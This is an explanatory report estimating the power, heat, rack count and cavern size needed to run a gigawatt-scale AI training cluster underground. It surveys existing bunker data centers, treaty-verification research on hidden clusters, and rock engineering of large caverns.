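# Whether a Frontier-Scale AI Training Run Could Physically Fit Underground

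## What would have to go underground?

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model. It lasts weeks to months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once. Companies house those chips in data centers, usually large, plain buildings on open land near a power line. The largest now draw as much electricity as a city, and almost all of it becomes heat. Running the same machines in rock caverns or a disused mine would face engineering limits on space, floors, heat, electricity, fire, damp and construction time. How tight those limits are depends on how much equipment there is and how much of it has to go underground.

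### From electricity to heat

AI models are trained on accelerators, processors built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. They sit in racks, cabinets a little taller than a person. A cluster is a large group of racks working on one job, together with the equipment that keeps them running. Ordinary processors feed data to the accelerators, switches and optical fibers connect the racks, and storage drives hold the training data and saved copies of the half-trained model. Transformers and converters lower the grid's high voltage in stages to the roughly one volt that a chip uses. Pumps, heat exchangers and often chillers (large refrigerators for water) remove the heat. The accelerators take only about 40% of an AI data center's power, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI.

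All this equipment is kept close together because most large runs use synchronous training. Every accelerator does its share of a step and exchanges results with the others before starting the next, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Low-communication training reduces the need for proximity by letting separate groups of accelerators work alone for many steps between exchanges.

IT power, the electricity that computing equipment uses, is often confused with facility power, which also includes cooling, power conversion and lighting. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power. Across the 99 sites in its database, IT power totals 15.7 gigawatts (GW) and facility power totals 20.4 GW, or 30% more.

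Nearly every watt becomes heat because a computer does no lasting physical work, such as lifting a load. Its chips charge and discharge microscopic capacitors billions of times a second, and the energy of each charge warms the circuit. The light pulses that carry the results out of the building through glass fiber have far too little power to matter. Transformers lose some power as heat, friction in the pipes turns the pumps' work into heat, and chillers release the electricity they use as heat along with the heat they move. So a data center with 1,000 megawatts (MW) of facility power releases 1,000 MW of heat, as much as a million one-kilowatt room heaters, for as long as the run lasts. That heat must end up in a final heat sink: a river, a lake, the sea, the ground or the outside air.

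### One run, one site, one fleet

News reports often give a single figure for "the power of AI training" without specifying whether it covers one run, one site or one company. These figures can differ by a factor of ten or more.

The best-documented power figures for single runs are also the smallest. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, puts the largest runs of that year at 100 to 150 MW each. Its top examples are Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI trained on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a data center with a peak facility power of around 150 MW. OpenAI's GPT-4, one generation earlier, needed 22 MW. Little new data has come out since the white paper. In August 2026, a chart in Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, based on Epoch's model database, still put the record at "over one hundred megawatts", with the caveat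 that power data are sparse.

For one newer run, GPT-5.5, we can estimate at least an upper limit on power. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had trained GPT-5.5 at its Abilene site in Texas, but gave no power figure. Epoch AI estimates that only about 0.3 GW was operating at Abilene that month. If the whole run took place there, it cannot have drawn more than that, and it probably drew less, because a site seldom uses all its chips for one job.

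Sites are much larger than individual training runs. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 MW of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, was next with 1,037 MW, followed by Abilene with 824 MW. At the average ratio of facility power to IT power, 1.30, Colossus 2 would need about 1,600 MW in total, more than ten times as much as the Grok runs. But one run may not use a whole site, because several customers may share it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. The same chips also serve finished models to customers and run smaller experiments. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that AI power was split roughly equally among training, experiments and serving users.

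The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, it would double more than once during the years needed to dig an underground site.

A company's whole fleet is larger still and spread over many sites. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, by its own account. In a memo to investors described by Quartz (2026), it put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, though it had an obvious interest in making its rival look small. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses both figures as starting points, with wide error bars on the second. For the other large developers, it estimates chips rather than watts, measured in H100-equivalents (one is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip). Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million at the end of 2025 and Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million. Those fleets typically have roughly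 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which implies about 1.6 GW and 1 GW of IT power. These are the latest estimates with some evidence behind them, but they are already out of date. OpenAI told its investors to expect 30 GW by 2030, and its Stargate project alone has seven American sites with a combined total of over 9 GW planned, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

The cavern would have to hold a single training run, and single runs are growing. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They start from the computation used to train a frontier model, which grows four- to fivefold a year. Power grows more slowly because the leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, and because runs are getting longer, which spreads the same work over more days. Dividing 4.5-fold growth in computation by 1.4 for efficiency and by 1.15 for duration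 gives power growth of about 2.8-fold a year, near the top of the forecast range of 2.2 to 2.9.

The upper end is open to some doubt because the forecast does not model in detail whether anyone could supply so much electricity. Many runs also already exceed 100 days, and the forecasters concede that developers unwilling to let runs grow much longer may settle for less computation instead of building bigger clusters. EPRI's nearer-term forecast of 1 to 2 GW per run by 2028 requires less extrapolation. A frontier run will therefore likely need a gigawatt within about two years, while the public record supports a figure of 100 to 300 MW today.

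### The rack

Most of the equipment in the cavern would be thousands of identical computer cabinets. NVIDIA's current design, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and several manufacturers build it. Lenovo rates its version at 135 kilowatts (kW), with peaks up to 155 kW, while a rack in a conventional data center commonly uses about 10 kW. The cabinet is 600 mm wide, 1,068 mm deep and 2,294 mm high, so it occupies 0.64 square meters of floor.

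Lenovo's parts list gives weights of 185 kg for the empty cabinet, 29 kg for each of the 18 trays that hold the chips, 17 kg for each of nine switch trays, and 11 kg for each of two small network switches. That makes about 880 kg, before the power supplies, copper conductors, cable bundles, pipes and coolant. *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* (Jackes, 2026), a vendor's blog post, gives 1.36 tonnes for the finished rack. The source is weak, but the uncounted parts could plausibly account for the other 480 kg.

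Air cannot carry 135 kW out of such a small box at any practical speed, so the rack relies on liquid cooling. A pump pushes liquid through metal plates on the hottest chips, and pipes carry the warmed liquid away. With supply water at 25°C, the rack needs 59 liters a minute, and the water warms by nearly 30°C as it absorbs the heat. With supply water at 45°C, it needs 177 liters a minute, because each liter can absorb only about a third as much heat before the chips get too hot.

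Storage drives, network plugs and some power electronics still depend on fans. Lenovo's product guide and M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025) both give a split of 90% of the heat to liquid and 10% to air. Lenovo's interactive model of the same rack has 118 kW going to liquid and 18 kW to air (about 87% and 13%). In a closed space, it is safer to plan for the larger air share.

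NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. It keeps 72 GPUs and nearly the same outer dimensions, but its trays have no fans. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet specifies 100% liquid cooling with supply water at 45°C. Dry coolers, which are outdoor radiators with fans, can often cool water that warm without refrigeration. The rack also contains capacitors to reduce the steep power swings that AI workloads cause.

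Estimates of how much power a Vera Rubin rack needs differ. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of the new GPUs into a 100 MW site, in a configuration it calls MaxLPS. That is 2.5 kW per GPU, or 180 kW of site power per rack. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server manufacturer's site design, sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack and allows 5 MW for every 1,152 GPUs, which comes to 4.3 kW per GPU and 312 kW per rack. Supermicro's power allowance probably includes a good margin. A gigawatt would supply about 5,600 racks by NVIDIA's figures and 3,200 by Supermicro's.

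NVIDIA has announced an even denser design, Kyber, but its power and release date are still too uncertain to size a cavern around. In 2025 the company showed it as a rack of up to 600 kW, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. The version displayed in 2026 seemed to have lost half its GPU density, and Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on such systems, could not tell whether it was now a 300 kW rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relays an analyst firm's account of trouble with the circuit board that links the chips. NVIDIA replied only that its roadmap was intact.

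Denser racks save floor space but don't reduce the heat, because a gigawatt of equipment releases a gigawatt of heat whether it fills 7,000 racks or 1,500.

### Two worked cases

The main worked example, the gigawatt case, assumes 1,000 MW of facility power, all of which leaves as heat, and about 7,000 racks of 130 kW each. The 200 MW case is a fifth the size, with about 1,400 of the same racks. The gigawatt case represents the runs that forecasters expect around 2028, and the 200 MW case represents a run at or a little above the scale of the best-documented ones so far.

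The estimate of 7,000 racks is too high. At 130 kW each, they would use 910 MW of the facility's 1,000 MW, leaving only 90 MW for cooling and everything else, which is less than most real sites need. At Epoch AI's average ratio of facility power to IT power, the IT equipment would get 1,000 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 770 MW. Some of that goes to network and storage equipment outside the accelerator racks. Epoch AI accounts for this equipment with a median factor of 1.14, which leaves 770 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 675 MW for the accelerator racks, enough for about 5,200 of them.

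As a check, EPRI describes the plan for Abilene as 1.2 GW for 400,000 GPUs. At 72 GPUs to a rack, that is about 5,600 racks, or 4,600 per gigawatt.

Seven thousand racks is still a reasonable number for planning floor space, because the network, storage and management equipment also needs racks. The roughly 1,800 positions left for that equipment may be too few. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a small reference design, has 12 management racks for every 8 compute racks, although a large site can presumably share such equipment and need fewer management racks per compute rack.

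| | Gigawatt case | 200 MW case |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power, equal to heat released | 1,000 MW | 200 MW |
| Rack places | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| Accelerator racks at today's overheads | about 5,200 | about 1,040 |
| Accelerators | about 375,000 | about 75,000 |
| H100-equivalents | about 950,000 | about 190,000 |
| Bare footprint of all cabinets | 4,500 m² | 900 m² |
| Weight, if every place holds a 1.36-tonne rack | 9,500 tonnes | 1,900 tonnes |

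The H100-equivalent figures use Epoch's estimate that one GPU of this generation equals 2.53 H100s. For comparison, xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The total computation in a run is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, so these figures show how fast a site could train a model but don't set an upper limit on the model.

Average consumption will be lower than the table's figures. Epoch AI finds that data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The pipes and cables must still handle the peak. Even with liquid cooling, each current rack releases 13 to 18 kW of heat into the cavern air, so 7,000 racks would release 90 to 125 MW. Vera Rubin racks would keep most of that heat out of the air.

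### Fully buried or partly buried

A bare footprint of 4,500 square meters is smaller than a soccer field. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that Abilene's plot covers 3.5 square kilometers. Its roughly 5,600 racks, pushed together, would take up about a thousandth of that. Much of the rest is open ground, roads and aisles, but a large share of the machinery also stands outside the computer halls. The size of the job depends heavily on whether that machinery goes underground too.

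Some equipment has to stay close to the chips. The GPUs in a rack are connected by copper links, which work only over very short distances at these speeds. The last power conversion steps also have to happen within a few meters of the chips, because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. The GB300 rack distributes electricity internally at about 50 volts, so 135 kW requires 2,700 amperes, compared with about 170 amperes at 800 volts. Losses in a conductor rise with the square of the current, so a given copper bar would waste about 250 times as much power at the lower voltage.

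Tarre (2026) reports in *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories* that NVIDIA wants to supply the racks with 800-volt direct current, replacing several stages of alternating-current conversion. That would let some converters sit farther from the racks, though still in or near the cavern. The units that pump coolant through the racks and transfer its heat to a larger water circuit also belong close to the racks, as do the network switches, the local transformers and any batteries that cover short power interruptions.

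Other equipment can stand far from the chips, and much of it works better in the open. Chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers release heat to the atmosphere and need a lot of moving air. Backup generators need fresh air to burn fuel and somewhere to send their exhaust. A site may have many of them. Epoch AI cites plans for 238 diesel generators at one of the data centers that Amazon is building for Anthropic. The main substation, where high-voltage lines from the grid arrive and large transformers make the first reduction in voltage, can also stay above ground and send power down by cable.

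A partly buried site has its racks and their immediate support equipment in the rock and its chillers, generators and main substation on the surface, with pipes and cables running between the two. A fully buried site puts all of that machinery underground. It needs more excavated space and far more ventilation, and it must still release its heat into a body of water, the surrounding ground or the air outside.

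The two versions also differ in how much heat must leave through the openings in the rock. A fully buried gigawatt site releases all 1,000 MW of its heat underground. A partly buried site releases about 770 MW underground from the IT equipment, plus the losses from nearby pumps and converters, while the electricity used by the chillers turns to heat outdoors. Using 1,000 MW for both overstates the partly buried site's underground heat load by less than 30%.

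## Has anyone built or studied an underground cluster of this size?

No known underground site comes close to using a gigawatt of power. The two largest AI sites, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, are both groups of surface buildings. Underground data centers exist, but their operators mostly chose them for security, and nobody designed them for a training run.

### Data centers already in rock

*Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) finds that most underground projects occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters. According to Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly, why not bury them all*, they usually occupy unused parts of mines, and some of those mines are still active.

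Iron Mountain, a records-storage company, runs a data center called WPA-1 in a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs the Pionen data center in a wartime shelter about 30 meters below Stockholm and is converting a second bunker in Gothenburg. *Data Centre in a Mine Located in The Alps* (Madgula, 2025) reported that a data center called Intacture was under construction in October 2025 inside the working San Romedio mine in the Italian Alps. It shares the mine with stores of cheese, wine and apples.

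Because these operators reused old spaces, we can learn little from their experience about the cost of digging new ones. They also had to fit their data centers into the space available, while a training cluster would need a space that suits its machines. The natural coolness that operators like to mention is weak evidence that a training cluster would stay cool underground. The mine at Boyers stays at about 12 to 13°C, but much of it holds documents and film, which give off no heat.

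The power the servers actually draw is more important. Advertised capacity is a poor guide to it, because an operator may quote what a site could supply after future expansion. A hall with 1,000 conventional racks at 10 kW each would use 10 MW, about 6% of the IT power in the 200 MW case.

In May 2026, the Chinese company Highlander was running an enclosed, partly submerged data center in the sea off Shanghai at 2.3 MW, out of 24 MW planned, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The figures come from company statements and press reports.

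| Site | Setting | Status | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Mountain WPA-1 | Former limestone mine | In use | Unconfirmed |
| Pionen | Former civil defense shelter | In use | Unconfirmed |
| Intacture | Working mine | Under construction in October 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Highlander, Shanghai | Partly under water | In use | 2.3 MW |
| 200 MW case | Caverns or mine | Worked example | 200 MW |
| Gigawatt case | Caverns or mine | Worked example | 1,000 MW |

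"Unconfirmed" means that the load in use still needs checking, not that it is small.

Governments also keep computers underground. The American command center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado has operated since 1967. Miller notes that little is public about such places. The public record therefore can't rule out a large secret site.

### New interest in 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks knocked the data centers offline and disrupted banking and payments. Miller writes that the strikes prompted industry discussion of putting data centers underground, though he calls this solution expensive and says it doesn't suit every location.

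The largest project for which officials are considering underground construction is the UAE's planned 5 GW AI campus. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites six unnamed people familiar with the plans. Four said the project would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer campus, and that officials were considering putting some of the buildings underground. Two said facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains.

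This is still far from a plan to put a gigawatt in a cavern. The project's first phase is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, whose first 200 MW was due to start in 2026. Two people told Reuters this phase would go ahead largely as planned, with some added protection against air attack. Nobody gave a figure for how much of the project might go underground, and Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

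In Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Kantarcioglu of Virginia Tech said that burying the big cloud companies' facilities would be costly because they are so large, and that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in several regions. This is sound advice for a bank's records, but it helps less with a training run. The developer can store copies of the half-trained model elsewhere, but would need a second cluster of similar size to continue the run after an attack.

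### A gigawatt on 30 acres

The Renaissance System, a company founded in 2026, says it has a full-scale design. In October it announced a design for an underground data center that it says could support up to 1,000 MW of IT load on 30 acres, without grid electricity or municipal water. Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, reports that the performance figures are design targets. The company plans to license the design to builders and hopes to sign its first agreements in Virginia in early 2027, if investors and permitting authorities agree.

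The floor area is believable. Thirty acres is about 121,000 square meters, and the cabinets in the gigawatt case would cover less than 4% of that.

Energy is the harder part. With 1,000 MW of IT power and the average overhead of 30%, the site would need about 1,300 MW, more than the gigawatt case. Solar panels covering all 30 acres would produce about 24 MW at noon, assuming 20% efficiency, or 2% of the need. The rest would have to come from fuel or a reactor on the site, or from a private power line. All 1,300 MW would leave as heat, nearly 11 kW for every square meter of the plot, which is more than ten times the strength of full midday sunlight. Soil and rock conduct heat far too slowly to remove that much, so a large flow of water or air would have to carry it off. Salivio's article doesn't identify the power source or the final heat sink. Until the company publishes both, the announcement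 shows commercial interest in a gigawatt underground but is not evidence that the design would work.

### Objections in the trade press

In *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*, an article for the technology site BGR, Fadilpasic (2026) gives the usual case against underground data centers. Builders would need a shell strong enough to carry the soil above it and would have to pay for drilling, insulation and waterproofing. Each expansion would require more drilling or blasting. Fadilpasic considers air quality the biggest challenge, because an underground site needs expensive ventilation and humidity control to match conditions that a surface building gets almost for free. Old mines avoid much of the construction cost, but few are close to a power source and already have the necessary connections.

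The article doesn't quantify these objections, and they don't all apply equally to a cavern. The weight of soil is a problem for a building built in a pit and covered over, but in strong rock, a well-shaped cavern roof carries much of the load itself. Air quality matters in any closed space, but liquid cooling removes most of the heat that ventilation would otherwise have to handle. The objection about expansion is stronger, because developers keep enlarging their sites and a company that can add a hall only by blasting is at a disadvantage.

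Power supply may be the most serious problem with reusing mines. A mine's electrical connection serves hoists, pumps and fans, and few mines would have hundreds of megawatts to spare. A training run would therefore probably need a new supply.

Keeping out sunlight would reduce an underground site's cooling needs only slightly, though Fadilpasic also lists it as an advantage. An insulated roof might let in 15 watts per square meter on a hot day, so even 500,000 square meters of roof would admit only 7.5 MW, less than 1% of the heat that the machines in the gigawatt case release.

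He thinks underground data centers are much more feasible than orbital ones, but too difficult for companies to consider seriously when they can buy land and build on it. A government worried about missiles might weigh the tradeoff differently.

### The underwater study

The closest thing to a feasibility study of a training run in an enclosed, hard-to-reach place comes from research on international AI agreements. If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would want to check that the others had no undeclared clusters. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents housed in capsules on the seabed.

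They estimate the load at 150 to 200 MW. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW, and the other server parts and the network would bring the total to around 150 MW. That matches the peak power of the site where xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on a similar number of H100s. Their upper figure allows for newer, denser hardware, but it probably overstates the need, because newer chips do more work per watt. 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 105 MW at the gigawatt case's ratio of about 950 per megawatt.

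At 2 MW per capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules. With 15 to 30 meters between their centers, they would occupy 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater capsule has reached 2 MW. Microsoft's best-known test, which ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 240 kW for 864 servers.

Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable for a cluster on the seabed, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts and the sea would absorb the heat. Networking is harder, because copper links between racks work over only about 3 meters and the optical links usual in the first layer of switches reach roughly 50 meters. The most serious problem is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix network faults by unplugging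 a part, cleaning it and plugging it back in. Nobody can do that in a sealed capsule on the seabed, so the operator would have to raise the capsule or install a lot of spare equipment. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-funded state that cared more about secrecy than cost would try.

They judge underground sites much easier to maintain than underwater ones, which is plausible because a technician can walk up to a rack in a cavern. However, they offer no calculations for an underground cluster, and their underwater results only partly carry over. The finding on power should hold, because high-voltage cables can run down a tunnel as well as along the seabed. The network should be easier to lay out in a few large halls than in 100 separate capsules, although thick rock between halls would lengthen the cables. The cooling result doesn't carry over, because a cavern is surrounded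 by rock instead of seawater, so an operator would have to pipe the heat to a final heat sink.

### What other work on AI agreements assumes

Other researchers in this field treat underground sites as possible without examining the engineering. In a footnote to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues say they expect building underground to cost more and involve more people than ordinary construction, but they cite no source. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart note that geophysical sensors can reveal underground construction but may not show whether it is for a data center. They estimate from NVIDIA's server specifications that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, but their entry on underground construction doesn't discuss how to house or cool that many chips in rock.

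*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the most recent of these works, mentions underground facilities only in a short passage on seismic sensing. It estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 MW, which is close to the ratio in the two worked cases. It also compares the number of AI chips produced with the number that can be traced to an owner, and estimates that roughly a million chips worldwide are unaccounted for. The gigawatt case needs about 375,000, so chip counts alone can't exclude a secret cluster of that size, though a large share of the untraced chips would have to be in one place. The paper considers even a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, and says that deliberate concealment needs more research.

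Together, these works suggest that ordinary buildings are the easiest option, underground sites are harder and underwater sites are the hardest. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers draw on one another. Teague and colleagues thank Baker and Scher for their input, Baker and colleagues thank Scher and Thiergart, and Koopmanschap and Barten build on the work of both groups. None of them estimates how much harder or more expensive an underground site would be.

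Neither these works nor the Renaissance announcement provides an engineering study of a gigawatt underground cluster. One may exist in the tunneling literature or in the private files of a company or government. Without it, the case has to rest on evidence from other industries that have solved parts of the problem. Hydropower companies have dug large caverns for heavy machines, a few countries have run nuclear reactors inside rock, and the operators of mines and road tunnels have long experience with ventilation, water and fire.

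## Can rock caverns be made large enough, and will their floors carry the machines?

Builders have dug caverns much wider than a data hall needs. The gigawatt case requires roughly 70,000 to 105,000 square meters of floor, which would fit on two storeys in about 1.4 to 2.1 km of cavern 25 m wide. Hydropower companies have excavated far more than that at a single site. Whether a particular site has room depends mainly on its rock. Supporting the machines' weight is easier, at least on the bottom floor.

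### What limits the width of a roof

Underground rock is squeezed by the weight above it and by pressure from the sides. When a crew digs a cavern, the surrounding rock has to carry the load that the removed rock carried. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern* (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rock fails and loosens wherever the new stress exceeds its strength. Rock resists squeezing much better than pulling, so engineers give large caverns arched or domed roofs, where most of the load squeezes the rock.

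How hard a cavern's roof is to hold up depends mostly on its span, the unsupported width from wall to wall, and much less on its length. If the rock stays equally good, a hall 25 m wide can be 400 m long instead of 100 m without its roof becoming much harder to support. A designer who needs more floor space can therefore make a cavern longer instead of wider.

Natural cracks, which geologists call joints, often affect a cavern's stability more than the strength of the rock between them. Most rock has two to four sets of roughly parallel joints, according to the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute's handbook *Using the Q-system* (2025). The joints divide the rock into blocks, and a roof can fail when blocks slide or drop out of it. Small blocks, smooth joints and soft clay fillings make this more likely. Water does too, because it pushes joints apart and can soften or wash out the clay.

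Vertical pressure in hard rock increases by about 2.7 megapascals (MPa) per 100 m of depth. Moderate pressure clamps the blocks of rock together, and a cavern close to the surface may have too little. At great depth, slabs of rock can split off the walls and roof. NGI reports that this may begin when the largest stress approaches a fifth of the rock's compressive strength. For rock with a strength of 150 MPa, that would be 30 MPa, which the weight of the rock alone would produce at about 1,100 m.

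However, sideways stress can be much larger than the weight of the rock above would suggest, especially beside steep valleys. The main caverns of the Baihetan hydropower station in southwest China lie 260 to 330 m down, where the weight of the rock accounts for 7 to 9 MPa. *The Baihetan Hydropower Station Project in Jinsha River* (Zhang, 2024) reports measured stresses above 33 MPa there. Stress can also differ across a single site. *Deciphering the Time-Dependent Deformation and Failure Mechanism of the Large Underground Powerhouse* (Zu, Tao and Wang, 2025) found that higher stress on Baihetan's right bank made the rock there deform more over time than the rock on the left bank, and that parts of it needed extra reinforcement. Engineers therefore can't choose a cavern's span from a map and a depth alone, and have to drill into the rock to measure the stress.

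### The Q-system

In 1974 Nick Barton and two colleagues at NGI proposed a way to combine these properties into one score, Q:

Q = (RQD ÷ Jn) × (Jr ÷ Ja) × (Jw ÷ SRF)

RQD ÷ Jn represents the size of the blocks. RQD, the rock quality designation, is the percentage of a drill core that comes out in pieces longer than 10 cm, and Jn rises with the number of joint sets. Jr ÷ Ja represents friction. Jr is higher for rougher joints, and Ja is higher for weathered or clay-filled ones. In the last fraction, Jw falls as water pressure rises, and SRF, the stress reduction factor, rises when the rock is under too much or too little stress. Geologists find each value by matching what they see in the tunnel or the core to descriptions in a table. The scale runs from 0.001 for the worst rock to 1,000 for the best.

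Barton and his colleagues later added a rule for the widest roof that should stand without any support:

maximum unsupported span in meters = 2 × ESR × Q^0.4

The excavation support ratio (ESR) reflects how much risk is acceptable. NGI recommends 1.6 for permanent mine openings, 1.0 for power stations and storage rooms, and 0.8 for factories and public halls. It has no category for data centers, but a value between 0.8 and 1.0 seems right for a hall where people work among expensive machines. In good rock with a Q of 30, an ESR of 1.0 gives 2 × 1 × 3.9 = 7.8 m, and an ESR of 0.8 gives 6.2 m.

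A tenfold increase in rock quality (Q) multiplies the maximum unsupported span by only 2.5. A roof 25 m wide would need a Q of about 550 to stand without support, and very few sites have rock that good over the length of a cavern.

Supported roofs can be much wider. Rocscience's *Practical Rock Engineering Chapter 3 Rock Mass Classification*, a textbook chapter from a maker of engineering software, gives the example of a mine's ore-crushing chamber, 15 m wide and 2,100 m underground. The rock has large blocks and rough, clean joints, but the stress is so high that SRF is 15, which gives a Q of (90 ÷ 4) × (3 ÷ 1) × (1 ÷ 15) = 4.5. Under moderate stress, with an SRF of 1, the same rock would score 67.5. At a Q of 4.5 and the mining ESR of 1.6, the unsupported limit is 5.8 m. Yet the chapter recommends fairly light support for the 15 m chamber: steel bolts 2.3 m apart and 40 to 50 mm of sprayed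 concrete.

Rock bolts are steel rods fixed into holes drilled in the roof and walls. They pin loose blocks to the sound rock behind them, and sprayed concrete holds the smaller pieces between the bolts. Together they lock the blocks in place, so the rock itself forms an arch that carries most of the load. A rule of thumb in the same chapter gives the bolt length as 2 m plus 0.15 times the span divided by ESR, or 5.75 m for a 25 m span at an ESR of 1.0.

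The crew has to install this support before the roof collapses. Rocscience also reproduces estimates of how long unsupported roofs stand. On average, a 15 m span in very good rock lasts about 20 years, a 5 m span in fair rock a week, and a 1 m span in very poor rock half an hour. Crews therefore excavate a wide cavern in small steps, supporting each part before enlarging it.

NGI bases its support recommendations on records of existing excavations rather than on a theory of how rock fails. Its 1993 update used 1,050 records, mostly Norwegian, and a 2002 update added more than 900 from Norway, Switzerland and India. Most of the records describe hard, jointed rock and openings that never failed, so the advice is cautious for hard rock and less reliable for soft rock. In the collapses NGI examined, engineers had generally overlooked or poorly mapped a zone of weak rock. For large spans, NGI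 advises also modelling the specific cavern on a computer.

### The largest caverns

Asaoka and colleagues compare the dimensions of large caverns around the world, excluding mines and military sites. Seven of these caverns illustrate the range of sizes.

| Cavern | Use | Span | Height | Length | Rock above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan | Particle detector | 69 m | 94 m | Round | 600 m |
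| Gjøvik, Norway | Sports hall | 61 m | 25 m | 91 m | 25–50 m |
| Baihetan, China (each main hall) | Hydropower | 34 m | 88.7 m | 438 m | 260–330 m |
| Kazunogawa, Japan | Hydropower | 34 m | 54 m | 210 m | 500 m |
| Namikata, Japan | Gas storage | 26 m | 30 m | 430–485 m | 150 m |
| DUNE, United States (largest two) | Particle detector | 19.8 m | 28 m | 144.5 m | 1,500 m |
| CJPL, China (each of four) | Laboratory | 14 m | 14 m | 130 m | 2,400 m |

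Namikata is the closest match for a data center. Its caverns, which store liquefied petroleum gas, are more than 400 m long and almost exactly the width assumed in the gigawatt case. The deepest caverns in the table are also the narrowest, but this is weak evidence that depth limits width, because the experiments inside them may not have needed wider caverns.

The hall at Gjøvik hosted ice hockey matches during the 1994 Winter Olympics. *Gjøvik Olympic Hall*, a project page by Multiconsult, an engineering firm that worked on the hall, gives a capacity of 5,300 spectators and an excavated volume of 140,000 cubic meters. The rock is jointed gneiss, and the cover above the hall is thinner than the hall is wide. For a public hall with an ESR of 0.8, Barton's formula would require a Q of about 9,000 for a 61 m roof to stand unsupported. The Q scale ends at 1,000, so by this formula a roof that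 wide would need support in any rock.

The Hyper-Kamiokande neutrino detector shows how much effort a still larger span takes at depth. The designers first planned a dome 14 m high. In their simulation with the least favorable measured stress, the rock failed in tension up to about 20 m above the roof. The longest anchors, tensioned steel cables 22 m long, needed about 4 m of grip in sound rock, so they could hold failed rock only up to 18 m above the roof. Raising the dome to 21 m reduced the depth of failure to about 15 m, within the anchors' reach, but required more digging. The finished cavern has 2,099 anchors and a layer of sprayed concrete 30 cm thick.

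Even so, the rock in the dome moved more than the builders expected, though they had drilled 725 m of exploratory holes and dug 96 m of small tunnels at a site that was very good by Japanese standards. They had to halve the stiffness they had assumed for the rock. Thin weak layers slipped and overloaded some anchors. This was dangerous because a broken anchor can pass its load to its neighbors and start a collapse. In September 2024, with the walls partly dug, cracks appeared in the sprayed concrete along one weak layer. The builders stopped digging, put up scaffolding and installed more anchors. They finished in July 2025.

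A computing cluster does not need a single room 69 m across. Baihetan is a better guide to how much space one project can create in total. It has a main hall on each bank of the river, each with eight 1,000 MW generators. Zhang counts 364 caverns with a total excavated volume of 25 million cubic meters. *Key technical innovations in the construction of Baihetan Hydropower Station Project* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) gives the same volume and a total length of about 217 km for the tunnels, shafts and caverns.

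Even there, weak layers and closely jointed basalt crossing the site limited the spans. The original design for the water system had round chambers up to 60 m in diameter, each serving three generators. The designers reduced the diameter to 48 m by assigning two generators to each chamber and moving some gates to a separate cavern. A data center could reduce its spans this way more easily, since racks can be divided among halls in almost any number.

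### A weak layer through the hall

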